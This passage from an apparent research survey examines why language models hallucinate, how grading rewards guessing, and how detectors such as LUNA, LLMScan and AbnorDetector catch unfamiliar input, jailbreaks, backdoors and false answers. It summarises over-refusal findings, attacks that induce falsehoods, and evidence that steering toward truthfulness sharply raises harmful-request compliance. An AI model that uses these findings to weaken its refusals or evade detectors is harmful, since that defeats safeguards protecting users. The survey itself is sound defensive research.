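The proof considers errors above the threshold first. The model generates each of them with probability greater than 1/|E|, but each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the model wrongly rejects valid texts. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid texts there can receive at most 1/|E| each, and at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest of that probability must go to errors.

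When a model answers questions, the ratio is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model gets 10 per cent of the quiz wrong and δ is 0.01, at least about 18 per cent of its answers will be false (0.2 − 0.005 − 0.01).

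The bound is informative only if δ is small, which Kalai and colleagues expect after ordinary pre-training. It assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the set of plausible texts is finite, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data. They call the last assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors when it fails. But because the proof involves no distribution shift, it shows that hallucination can occur without any.

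Models do badly on the imaginary quiz when facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a person's name reveals the birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the date can't work it out. For facts of this kind, a second bound uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once among a billion examples and the model is perfectly calibrated, it will get at least 19 per cent of birthday questions wrong. With a million examples, the correction for sample size is much larger and the bound drops to about 8 per cent. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much had not been seen.

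Unfamiliarity still matters, since the model fails on birthdays it never saw. But an unseen question is not necessarily out-of-distribution. A question about an obscure person's birthday is the same sort of question as many in the training data, even though that sample happened not to include that person.

Rarity doesn't explain every error either. Details of books and articles usually appear in several places, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, though the word has only one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model processing tokens instead of letters, since DeepSeek-R1 gets the count right by spelling the word out step by step. Their 2025 paper does list distribution shift as a cause of errors, alongside mistakes in the training data and problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable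 time. Its example of distribution shift is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and returns "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in the sense of the proof, and training after pre-training can make a real model more like this program.

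### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to do this because developers choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" has none. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

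Telling a model to guess can greatly increase how often it answers wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong and left the rest unanswered. When instructed to make its best guess, it got 21.8 per cent right, a better result by accuracy alone, but 76.7 per cent wrong. The error rate nearly quadrupled although the questions were the same, so unfamiliarity can't explain the increase.

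Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

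### The cost of abstention

Suppose the pharmacy's bot gets 100 questions, of which 70 are familiar and 30 are not. It answers 90 per cent of the familiar ones correctly and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. With a perfect OOD detector, it could abstain on all 30 unfamiliar questions.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Abstain on all unfamiliar questions | 63 | 7 | 30 |

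Abstaining removes 24 of the bot's errors but also 6 of its right answers. This is clearly an improvement for medical advice, but on a test that counts only right answers it lowers the bot's score from 69 to 63. If each error subtracts L points, the bot scores 69 − 31L without abstaining and 63 − 7L with abstaining, so abstaining is better when L is more than a quarter.

The same trade-off appears in real models. In one of Kalai and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Pro answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, but its net score per question rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

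A real detector would also make mistakes. If it caught 80 per cent of the unfamiliar questions and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the familiar ones, the bot would give about 58 right answers and 11 wrong ones, assuming that within each group the flagged questions were no harder or easier than the rest. The bot would now lose 11 right answers to avoid 20 errors.

Even the perfect detector does not catch the seven wrong answers to familiar questions. The bot could reduce those by checking the leaflet, or by using an uncertainty measure such as fDBD to flag replies that may be wrong.

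## Does reducing hallucination make a model easier or harder to attack?

Reducing hallucination can make a model easier or harder to attack, depending on how developers do it and what the attacker wants. If an attacker wants the pharmacy's bot to tell customers something false, such as a two-hour wait between doses, a bot that sticks more firmly to the facts should resist him better. But some edits that make a model more truthful also make it refuse less, which can help attackers like the fake manager, who want the bot to do something it should refuse.

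### Attacks that produce falsehoods

In *LLM Lies* (2023), Yao, Ning and colleagues argued that hallucination may be "another view of adversarial examples". They collected common-sense questions that a model could answer and wrote a false answer to each, such as that Barry Diller founded Apple. They then ran a search that swapped tokens in the question and kept the swaps that made the false answer more probable. A second version started from random tokens and produced gibberish prompts.

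With altered questions, the attack worked 92 per cent of the time on Vicuna-7B and 54 per cent on Llama-2-7B, two small open models. With gibberish, it worked 81 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 31 per cent on Llama-2. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 26 questions, so they are rough. The gibberish attack involves all three concerns, since the input is unfamiliar, an attacker chose it, and the output is false.

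Yao and colleagues also offer a theorem about attention, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. In simplified form, the output of an attention block at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W eⱼ

where eⱼ is the list of numbers that represents token j, W is a fixed matrix, and the weights Aᵢⱼ add up to 1. Suppose the attacker wants the output that some token t would give. He adds e_t − eⱼ to every eⱼ, so that each becomes e_t, and the output is then W e_t whatever the weights are.

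The proof is correct, but its "perturbation" replaces the whole input with copies of one token. The proof also covers only a single block and lets the attacker choose any numbers as input, while a real attacker has to send tokens. The same argument works for a true answer, so the result isn't specific to falsehood.

The experiments are better evidence, though the altered questions often differed from the originals more than intended. The search limited how many tokens it replaced but did not check whether the question kept its meaning. One altered question asked where the Second World War started instead of when, and the altered question about Apple contained the name "Barry". *SECA* (Liang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later attack that uses natural rewordings, classifies the earlier method as a "gibberish" attack.

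So attackers can cause hallucinations, but it doesn't follow that hallucinations in general are adversarial, since models also get ordinary questions wrong.

Yao and colleagues also tried a defence in which the model declines to answer if it is too uncertain about its first token. With the threshold set to let every original question through, the defence blocked 46 per cent of the gibberish prompts and 62 per cent of the altered questions. An attacker could design prompts to get past this check, as with any detector.

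### Reworded questions and misleading documents

Giving the bot the leaflet is a common way to reduce hallucination, but this method can also fail under attack. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tests this by giving models a fixed document and letting the attacker change only the question. A judge model had to confirm that the original and changed questions implied each other. The table shows how often an adapted version of SECA turned a faithful answer into an unfaithful one.

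| Documents | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts on many topics | 24% | 10% |
| Long financial documents | 25% | 16% |
| Deliberately false texts | 70% | 57% |

In the last row, a model counts as hallucinating if it ignores a false document and tells the truth. Across all the documents, about 23 per cent of this attack's successes also involved abstention or hedging, which is not hallucination as defined in this report.

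The first two rows are still a problem for the pharmacy, because the document contained the answer and the question meant the same as before. These are worst cases found by a search, so customers' ordinary rewording should cause fewer errors. Sharma and colleagues also tested mostly small, fast models and left open whether large reasoning models fail in the same way.

Making a model more faithful to a supplied text can also make it easier to mislead, since a bot that repeats whatever its leaflet contains will also repeat a forged leaflet. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found a related problem when they steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow a supplied text that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Steering means changing a model's hidden states as it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, to push its behaviour in some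 direction. The steered models hallucinated less when the text contradicted their training, and they could still answer questions without a text, but irrelevant or misleading passages made them hallucinate more often.

### Truthfulness and refusal in Llama-3-8B

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of a conflict between reducing hallucination and refusing harmful requests, in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. They estimated a direction in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B associated with wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They then steered the model in the opposite direction at several strengths and measured its accuracy on held-out questions and its attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests.

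| Steering towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Accuracy and attack success do not rise in proportion. At strength 2, accuracy is 1.2 points above its starting level and attack success on AdvBench is 1.4 points above its own, so a developer who stopped there would hardly notice either effect. The next step adds 4.6 points of accuracy and almost 26 points of attack success. Even at the strongest setting, the model gets about three-quarters of the questions wrong.

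"Attack" is a strong word for these tests, because the sample requests in the paper are plain ones, such as asking for a program that steals information from someone's computer, with no disguise or fake manager. At strength 5, the model complied with most of the requests it was tested on.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested two published methods for making models more truthful, ITI and TruthX. Both raised attack success on the same model, so the problem is not limited to the direction Mahmoud and colleagues found. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, the unsteered model scores 34.8 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so the 14.4 comes from a different measure and can't be compared with other published scores.

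### The proposed cause and the repair

Mahmoud and colleagues blame attention heads, the many small units inside each attention block. To find the heads that favour wrong answers, they switch off one head at a time and record how far the log-probability of each answer falls. The head's score is

C = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer)

If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer, "two hours", by 0.5 and that of the right answer, "four hours", by 0.1, the head's score is the difference, 0.4. A positive score means that the head was raising the wrong answer's log-probability more than the right one's. A similar comparison of refusals with harmful replies identified the heads that support refusal. The two groups of heads overlapped, and steering towards truthfulness weakened heads in both.

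When the researchers interfered with the shared heads directly, attack success also rose. This fits the explanation, but it mainly shows that these heads matter for refusal. It doesn't show how much of the damage from steering passes through them. The search for refusal heads used 157 requests that the steered model had already answered, so it may have favoured heads that the steering affected.

Their repair applies to fine-tuning, meaning further training on a chosen task, which can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless. A sparse autoencoder first separates features linked to refusal from features linked to hallucination. Each training update g then loses the part that would change the refusal features:

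g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Π(g) is the part of the update that lies in the refusal directions. If an update is (3, 4) and only the second number affects refusal, the model gets (3, 0) instead. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B after training on common-sense questions. LoRA is a standard method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Training | Common-sense accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | The same, with harmful examples added to the training data |
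|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 0.8% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.2% | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| LoRA | 80.8% | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| With the repair | 82.7% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

In a control experiment, protecting 100 random features in each layer left attack success at 40 per cent in the last condition, which supports the choice of features. The repair also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a different family.

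But the repair has not been shown to remove the trade-off in the steering table. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it during fine-tuning, not steering, and accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose only from 34.8 to 36.5. They showed that a developer can teach a model a new task without losing its refusals. We don't yet know whether a model can keep its refusals and also get the large gain in truthfulness.

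### Is truthfulness to blame, or steering?

Large enough steering interventions reduce a model's output to near-random guessing, according to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025). *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering hidden states more strongly made text less fluent. Some steered replies that Mahmoud and colleagues print have the same problem. One begins "I'm't excited to talk about a virus" and then offers to guide the user through making it.

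General damage to the model probably does not fully explain the weaker refusal, because if steering had only damaged the model, its accuracy on TruthfulQA should not have risen. A good check would be to steer equally hard in a random direction and see whether refusal weakens as much. Steering in the opposite direction would also be informative, but Mahmoud and colleagues report results for it only at strength 1, where attack success fell to 0.2 per cent.

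Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a check in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards various traits with no obvious connection to refusal. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50, and damage to the model alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. In five of the six models, the size and sign of the effect depended closely on how far the steering overlapped with the model's internal pattern for refusal. But removing that overlap shrank the effect by only about a tenth to a quarter, so this pattern alone can't fully explain it.

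*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even steering a model toward a particular output format, which has nothing to do with truth, weakened refusal. This suggests that the weakening comes largely from steering itself, and that steering toward many aims, including truthfulness, can cause it.

The trade-off also varies with the model and with how carefully the method is applied. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three small models and discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, the average side effects often more than doubled. With it, steering that reduced hallucination usually had few side effects and left reasoning largely intact. The main exception for refusal was Llama-3.1-8B, which refused less often when steered to follow supplied text, even though that version of the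 method switched on only for relevant prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used a close relative of this model for most of their experiments, so some of the trade-off may be a weakness of that model family.

### Larger models and a contrary result

Results from one 8-billion-parameter model are weak evidence for a general rule. Mahmoud and colleagues also applied ITI to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and attack success rates on AdvBench were 26, 9 and 21 per cent respectively. These figures suggest that larger models aren't reliably harder to attack, but the table has no results for the same models without ITI, so we can't tell how much ITI affected these rates. In the experiments by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, the larger Qwen models were more sensitive to steering than the smaller ones.

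*From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two older models that take pictures as well as text, and found that methods for reducing hallucination could also protect against jailbreaks, and vice versa. OPERA, a method for reducing hallucination, cut the success rate of one attack on LLaVA-1.5 from 82.2 to 34.8 per cent. Goal Prioritization, a defence against jailbreaks, raised the share of correct answers on a test of visual errors from 19.6 to 32.4 per cent.

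They explain this by arguing that the two failures are mathematically similar. When they optimised a prompt to cause each failure, the gradients, which show how to change the prompt, pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.93, where 1 means the same direction). However, their "hallucination" objective rewards concentrating attention on one chosen position and does not measure whether the output is false, so the similarity may tell us more about attention than about hallucination.

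The opposite results can probably both be right. Llama-3-8B started with an attack success rate of 0.8 per cent, so almost any change to its refusals could only raise that rate. LLaVA-1.5 started at 82.2 per cent, so its rate had plenty of room to fall. The methods also differ. OPERA works on how the model distributes its attention, while Mahmoud and colleagues push the model's hidden states in a fixed direction.

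Comparisons between commercial models provide weaker evidence. GPT-6 Astra made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests and was also harder to attack. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the side effects of any one method, but it does show that a developer can improve both factual accuracy and resistance to attack.

### Retrieval and training to abstain

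Retrieval looks up documents and adds them to the prompt without changing the model's weights or refusal heads. The mechanism that Mahmoud and colleagues propose therefore gives no reason to expect retrieval to weaken refusal in the same way. The risk is that the retrieved text may contain false claims or a prompt injection.

Training a model to abstain does change its weights, which could make it easier or harder to attack. In the experiment above, fine-tuning on harmless questions raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.8 to 9.2 per cent, and fine-tuning on examples of abstention might do the same. But Son and colleagues found that abstention and refusal share much of their mechanism, so teaching a model to abstain on Zelvoritan might also make it more likely to refuse the fake manager. Mahmoud and colleagues tested neither retrieval nor abstention training. Their result is a reason for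 caution about editing a model's internals, but it is not a reason against giving the bot its leaflet.

### Over-refusal

A model can also become less informative as it becomes safer. Over-refusal, or false refusal, means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

Over-refusal is not hallucination, because the model states nothing false. A test that counts only false statements would give a perfect score to a bot that declines every question. But the customer still doesn't get a true answer, which Mahmoud and colleagues count as a loss of truthfulness "by omission".

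A model that refuses less often isn't necessarily more truthful, though. To show the benefit of a "truth-seeking" model, Mahmoud and colleagues use a question about race and crime that the ordinary model refuses to discuss. The truth-seeking model replies with crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model almost certainly hallucinated them.

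Models that refuse more harmless requests are not reliably safer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). For example, Airavata refused 41 per cent of the harmless requests and still complied with 12 per cent of the harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11 per cent and complied with 0.3 per cent. With only 21 models, the result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

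A comparison between models also can't rule out a trade-off within each model. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered a model in ways that strengthened refusal, it also refused more harmless requests, and steering it the other way had the opposite effect.

Better training data can ease this trade-off. Kim and Kim split each reply used in safety training into a stock refusal ("I can't help with that") and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety comparable. They conclude that stock refusals teach a model to react to superficial cues, such as the word "shoot".

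Developers who reduce over-refusal by steering need to test the steered model against real attacks. Goyal and Daumé found that every method they tried made models answer harmless requests more often while still refusing plainly worded harmful ones. But when the researchers put jailbreak text in front of the harmful requests, the steered models complied much more often than the originals.

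## Can one detector catch all three kinds of failure?

Researchers can adapt one method to all three kinds of failure, but so far they have built a separate detector for each. A single detector would suit the pharmacy well because it could monitor the bot's hidden states for failures without changing or steering the bot. Changing or steering the bot can weaken its refusals. But a single detector would work only if unfamiliar input, attacks and false answers all produce recognisable patterns in the hidden states.

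### How LUNA works

Song and colleagues tested this idea with LUNA, their framework, whose paper lists the three concerns together. LUNA reduces a model's processing of a text to a path through a small map, then scores the path.

LUNA first records the hidden states for each token. These are too large to analyse directly, so it compresses them with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most. This leaves between 3 and 2,048 numbers per token, depending on the setting.

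LUNA then sorts the compressed states into groups, using either a grid or a clustering algorithm. If LUNA keeps three numbers per state and divides the range of each into five equal parts, the grid has 5³ = 125 cells. The clustering algorithm finds 200, 400 or 600 groups of nearby states. Either way, a text becomes a path from group to group, such as 6 → 10 → 4.

From the paths of a set of reference texts, LUNA builds a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each move depends only on the current group:

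P(a → b) = (moves from a to b) / (all moves out of a)

If 60 of the 100 moves out of group 6 in the reference texts go to group 10, the move from 6 to 10 has a probability of 0.6. Song and colleagues also tried a hidden Markov model, which is more elaborate, but the plain chain took the top five places in every test.

The last step is to average a score over the text. For unfamiliar and adversarial input, this is the average probability of the moves. In one example, a sentence from a film review scores 0.78 originally and 0.34 when rewritten in a Shakespearean style, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the Shakespearean version.

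This score is only a rough guide to familiarity. If a group has 50 equally common next steps, each has a probability of 0.02, so an ordinary text that passes through several such groups will look unfamiliar.

For hallucination, LUNA scores the groups instead of the moves. Each group's score is the average truth of the labelled answers that passed through it. If ten answers passed through a group and two were true, the group scores 0.2. In an example from TruthfulQA, a model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air. The answer's average score was 0.04, and the group that the model entered at the word "denser" scored 0.01. LUNA can therefore suggest both whether an answer is wrong and where it went wrong.

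### LUNA's results

Song and colleagues tested three open models from 2023 on seven datasets. Two came from DecodingTrust: an out-of-distribution set of 8,730 restyled versions of 873 sentences from film reviews, and the adversarial set AdvGLUE++. For hallucination they used TruthfulQA and four sets of coding tasks. They counted a program as a hallucination if it failed any of its tests, and a description of code if another model judged it inaccurate.

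They tried 180 settings, which varied the compression, the grouping and the type of chain.

| Model | Test | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC | Best grouping | Settings included in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | OOD | 0.55 | 0.65 | Clusters | 51% |
| Alpaca-7b | Adversarial | 0.59 | 0.83 | Grid | 51% |
| Alpaca-7b | TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.71 | Either | 20% |
| Llama2-7b | OOD | 0.63 | 0.85 | Clusters | 50% |
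| Llama2-7b | Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.80 | Grid | 51% |
| Llama2-7b | TruthfulQA | 0.64 | 0.69 | Clusters | 33% |
| CodeLlama-13b | Writing code (HumanEval) | 0.69 | 0.90 | Clusters | 64% |
| CodeLlama-13b | Writing code (MBPP) | 0.67 | 0.73 | Either | 49% |
| CodeLlama-13b | Describing code (CodeSearchNet) | 0.66 | 0.70 | Clusters | 36% |
| CodeLlama-13b | Describing code (TL-CodeSum) | 0.70 | 0.74 | Either | 35% |

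The means are modest, and they exclude many settings. Song and colleagues included a setting only if the probabilities of its moves differed significantly between normal and abnormal texts (p < 0.05). For unfamiliar and adversarial input, the detector uses those same probabilities, so the filter tends to remove settings that don't work. If the excluded half did no better than guessing on Llama2-7b's OOD test, the mean over all 180 settings would be about 0.57 instead of 0.63.

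The best figures are too optimistic in a different way, because each is the highest of many results on the same test. The pharmacy would have to choose a setting before it knew which one worked best. Song and colleagues suggest choosing by other measurements, such as how closely the groups' scores match the true labels. This method picked the best setting for all four coding tasks, but for attacks on Alpaca it picked one with an AUROC of 0.75 when the best had 0.83. Song and colleagues also selected these measurements because they correlated with AUROC on the same tests, so the method might do worse on the pharmacy's messages.

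### How unified is LUNA?

LUNA is closer to a toolkit for building three detectors than to a single detector. The hallucination detector learns from answers labelled true or false, while the other two learn which moves are common in the reference texts. The best maps for Llama2-7b also differed, with 200 clusters for detecting unfamiliar input and a grid of about 760,000 cells for detecting attacks.

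If the pharmacy ran all three detectors, their false alarms would accumulate. If each detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary messages, independently of the others, at least one would flag about 14 per cent of them (1 − 0.95³).

The OOD test is also narrow. It uses restyled film reviews, so it tests whether LUNA can detect a change of style, but not whether it can detect a new subject or a made-up drug. The reference texts are film reviews too, so a detector built from them might flag a question about paracetamol just because it isn't a film review.

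Song and colleagues argue that LUNA surpasses two earlier methods that deal only with truthfulness, because it covers more concerns and can monitor an answer word by word. They did not run the methods on the same data, so they have not shown that LUNA is more accurate. LUNA's best AUROC on TruthfulQA with Llama2-7b was 0.69, barely above the 0.682 that Liu, Pourreza and colleagues got from NCI, which needs no truth labels. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that LUNA's added complexity helps much.

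*PoLLMgraph* (2024) uses similar state-transition modelling to detect hallucination only. It describes the choice of settings as crucial and calls for broader tests, especially on texts that differ greatly in meaning from the reference texts.

### Later detectors for several kinds of failure

Later work has mostly kept LUNA's general idea and changed the list of failures. *LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024) disturbs the model in two ways and measures the effects. It replaces each prompt token in turn with a dash and measures the change in the model's attention. It also skips each layer in turn and measures the change in the logit of the first output token. Five statistics summarise the token effects, and each layer adds one number, so a 32-layer model yields only 37 numbers. A small neural network then classifies these as normal or abnormal.

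Their AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 in all 56 tests, far above LUNA's. But the false answers in these tests, such as naming Paris as the capital of the Roman Republic, came from instructing the model to lie. The detector may have learned to recognise the instruction, or the state it puts the model in. If so, it might miss a mistake made without that instruction, such as a bot wrongly telling a customer to wait two hours.

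Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu (2025), in *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (named after tiny involuntary eye movements), disturb the model in only one way. They add a second copy of the signal that marks each token's position, then measure how far the model's attention and next-token probabilities shift. On jailbreaks, the AUROC was 1.000 in all nine tests. On SciQ's science questions, it was 1.000 with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.638 with Qwen2.5-14B. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests that each test had only about 50 examples. Melo and colleagues describe the method's generality as "potential".

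*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AbnorDetector, which uses the hidden state of the last input token. It compares the average activity of each layer on normal and abnormal examples and keeps the layers where the two differ most. One version uses the full hidden states from those layers, while a lighter version only counts how many numbers in each layer exceed a threshold. The average accuracy was 97 per cent for jailbreaks, 83 per cent for hallucinations and 92 per cent for backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker plants during training to make the model misbehave.

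To test hallucination detection, Zhou and colleagues attached ready-made right and wrong answers to each question and recorded the model's hidden states as it processed them, rather than using the model's own errors. For three of the four datasets, they also supplied a relevant text, so a wrong answer usually conflicted with something in the prompt. On TruthfulQA, which had no such text, the fuller version averaged only 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

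| Detector | Unfamiliar input | Attacks | False output | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUNA | Restyled film reviews | Altered sentences | Model's own answers and code | None |
| LLMScan | Not tested | Jailbreaks | Lies on request | Toxicity, backdoors |
| Microsaccade-inspired probing | Not tested | Jailbreaks | Untruthful answers | Toxicity, backdoors |
| AbnorDetector | Not tested | Jailbreaks | Ready-made wrong answers | Backdoors |

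None of the three later detectors covers unfamiliar input, so none repeats LUNA's attempt to catch all three kinds of failure. LLMScan and AbnorDetector also use a separately trained classifier for each kind of failure. Zhou and colleagues explain that different threats may need separate classifiers because the threats produce different patterns in the hidden states.

*SALLIE* (2026) comes closer to a single detector, but it covers fewer kinds of failure. It groups jailbreaks and prompt injections, in text and in images, into one "malicious" class and uses the same detector for both. These two have more in common than an attack and an ordinary error do, since in both cases someone has written text to take control of the model. SALLIE can also detect them before the model replies. A false answer can't be detected until the model has produced it, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so even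 a shared detector would have to run at two different points.

### Comparison with specialised detectors

The general detectors often match or beat other detectors, but the comparisons tend to favour the general ones. Zhou and colleagues compared AbnorDetector with GradSafe, which uses a model's gradients to detect jailbreaks. GradSafe averaged 66 per cent and missed every attack of one type, while the lighter version of AbnorDetector averaged 95 to 99 per cent. But AbnorDetector had trained on 100 examples of each type of attack in the test. The type that GradSafe missed uses a fixed template, which a classifier can easily learn from examples.

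The fuller version of AbnorDetector was almost perfect on a dataset of logic-based errors, where Lynx, a language model built to check answers for hallucinations, got 71 per cent. But on TruthfulQA, Lynx got 70 per cent and AbnorDetector averaged 68.

LLMScan's main advantage over RepE on jailbreaks was consistency. RepE, which reads concepts such as honesty and harmlessness from hidden states, was more accurate in seven of the twelve tests and LLMScan in four, with one tie. But RepE's accuracy fell as low as 70 per cent, while LLMScan's never fell below 95 per cent.

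Results for the same method can also vary greatly between papers. Melo and colleagues used the layer-skipping part of LLMScan as their baseline. On SciQ with Llama-3.1, it scored at most 0.70 in their tests, but Zhang, Goh and colleagues report 0.91 for the same part. Beating a baseline is weaker evidence for a new method when the baseline's score is this uncertain.

Hidden states may also add little information beyond what the output provides. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined all the output-side information available when the model answered. Adding hidden states then raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. They point out that most studies report how well hidden states do alone, or compare them with a weak baseline. The pharmacy would want to know whether a new detector catches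 errors that the existing checks miss, which a high score for the detector alone doesn't show.

Even for hallucination alone, no family of detectors was best on every benchmark in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026). Measures of uncertainty work well when a model lacks a fact, because its answers tend to vary. When it has confidently learned something false, its answers agree with each other, so comparing them with outside evidence works better.

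Specialised detectors have adopted many of the same methods. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, compresses hidden states with principal component analysis, as LUNA does, and measures their Mahalanobis distance from a benign region and a malicious one while the model writes its reply. It learns the malicious region from examples of jailbreaks, so there is no reason to expect a factual error, such as a wrong dose, to fall in that region.

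### Transfer to new data

A detector that works on one dataset can fail on another, even when the kind of failure is the same. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a set of answers that should be based on a supplied text. RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86 per cent of its answers on the structured-data task and in about half of those on the other two.

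A rule that flags every answer to the structured-data task and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, although it can't separate true answers from false ones within any task. ReDeEP, a leading detector, had 0.73 to 0.75. Much of ReDeEP's apparent skill could therefore come from recognising the task, which is easy to do from hidden states. Within the structured-data task alone, its AUROC with Llama-2-7B was 0.40, worse than guessing.

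They then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

| Detector (Llama-2-7B) | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, did best on RAGTruth but was no better than guessing on SQuAD.

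A detector for several kinds of failure could learn even more shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues took their normal messages from a collection of everyday instructions and their jailbreaks from four other sources, so a classifier could partly learn to tell the sources apart. The fuller version of AbnorDetector still caught between 91 and 100 per cent of the jailbreaks in two new sets, so it had learned more than the original templates. But the test didn't measure the false alarm rate on new kinds of harmless message, which the pharmacy's customers would often send.

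*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports better transfer for hallucination. Its detectors read the hidden states of a separate "observer" model, so they don't need access to the bot's own. On HaluEval, a set of questions and answers new to the detectors, the AUROC was between 0.837 and 0.943. The detectors could still rank the answers, but the threshold did not carry over well, so the pharmacy would need its own labelled examples to set a new one. Each detector also works with only one observer model.

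Detectors are also hard to transfer between language models, because the models' hidden states differ in size and layout. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) tries to make detectors easier to reuse by compressing each model's hidden states to a fixed size. The compression needs no labels, so only a small final classifier needs labelled examples of hallucination.

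### Transfer to new kinds of failure

A single detector would be most useful to the pharmacy if it caught failures it hadn't been trained on. The closest test of this concerns different kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of true and false statement, from definitions ("A triangle has three sides") to facts about fictional worlds. A classifier trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

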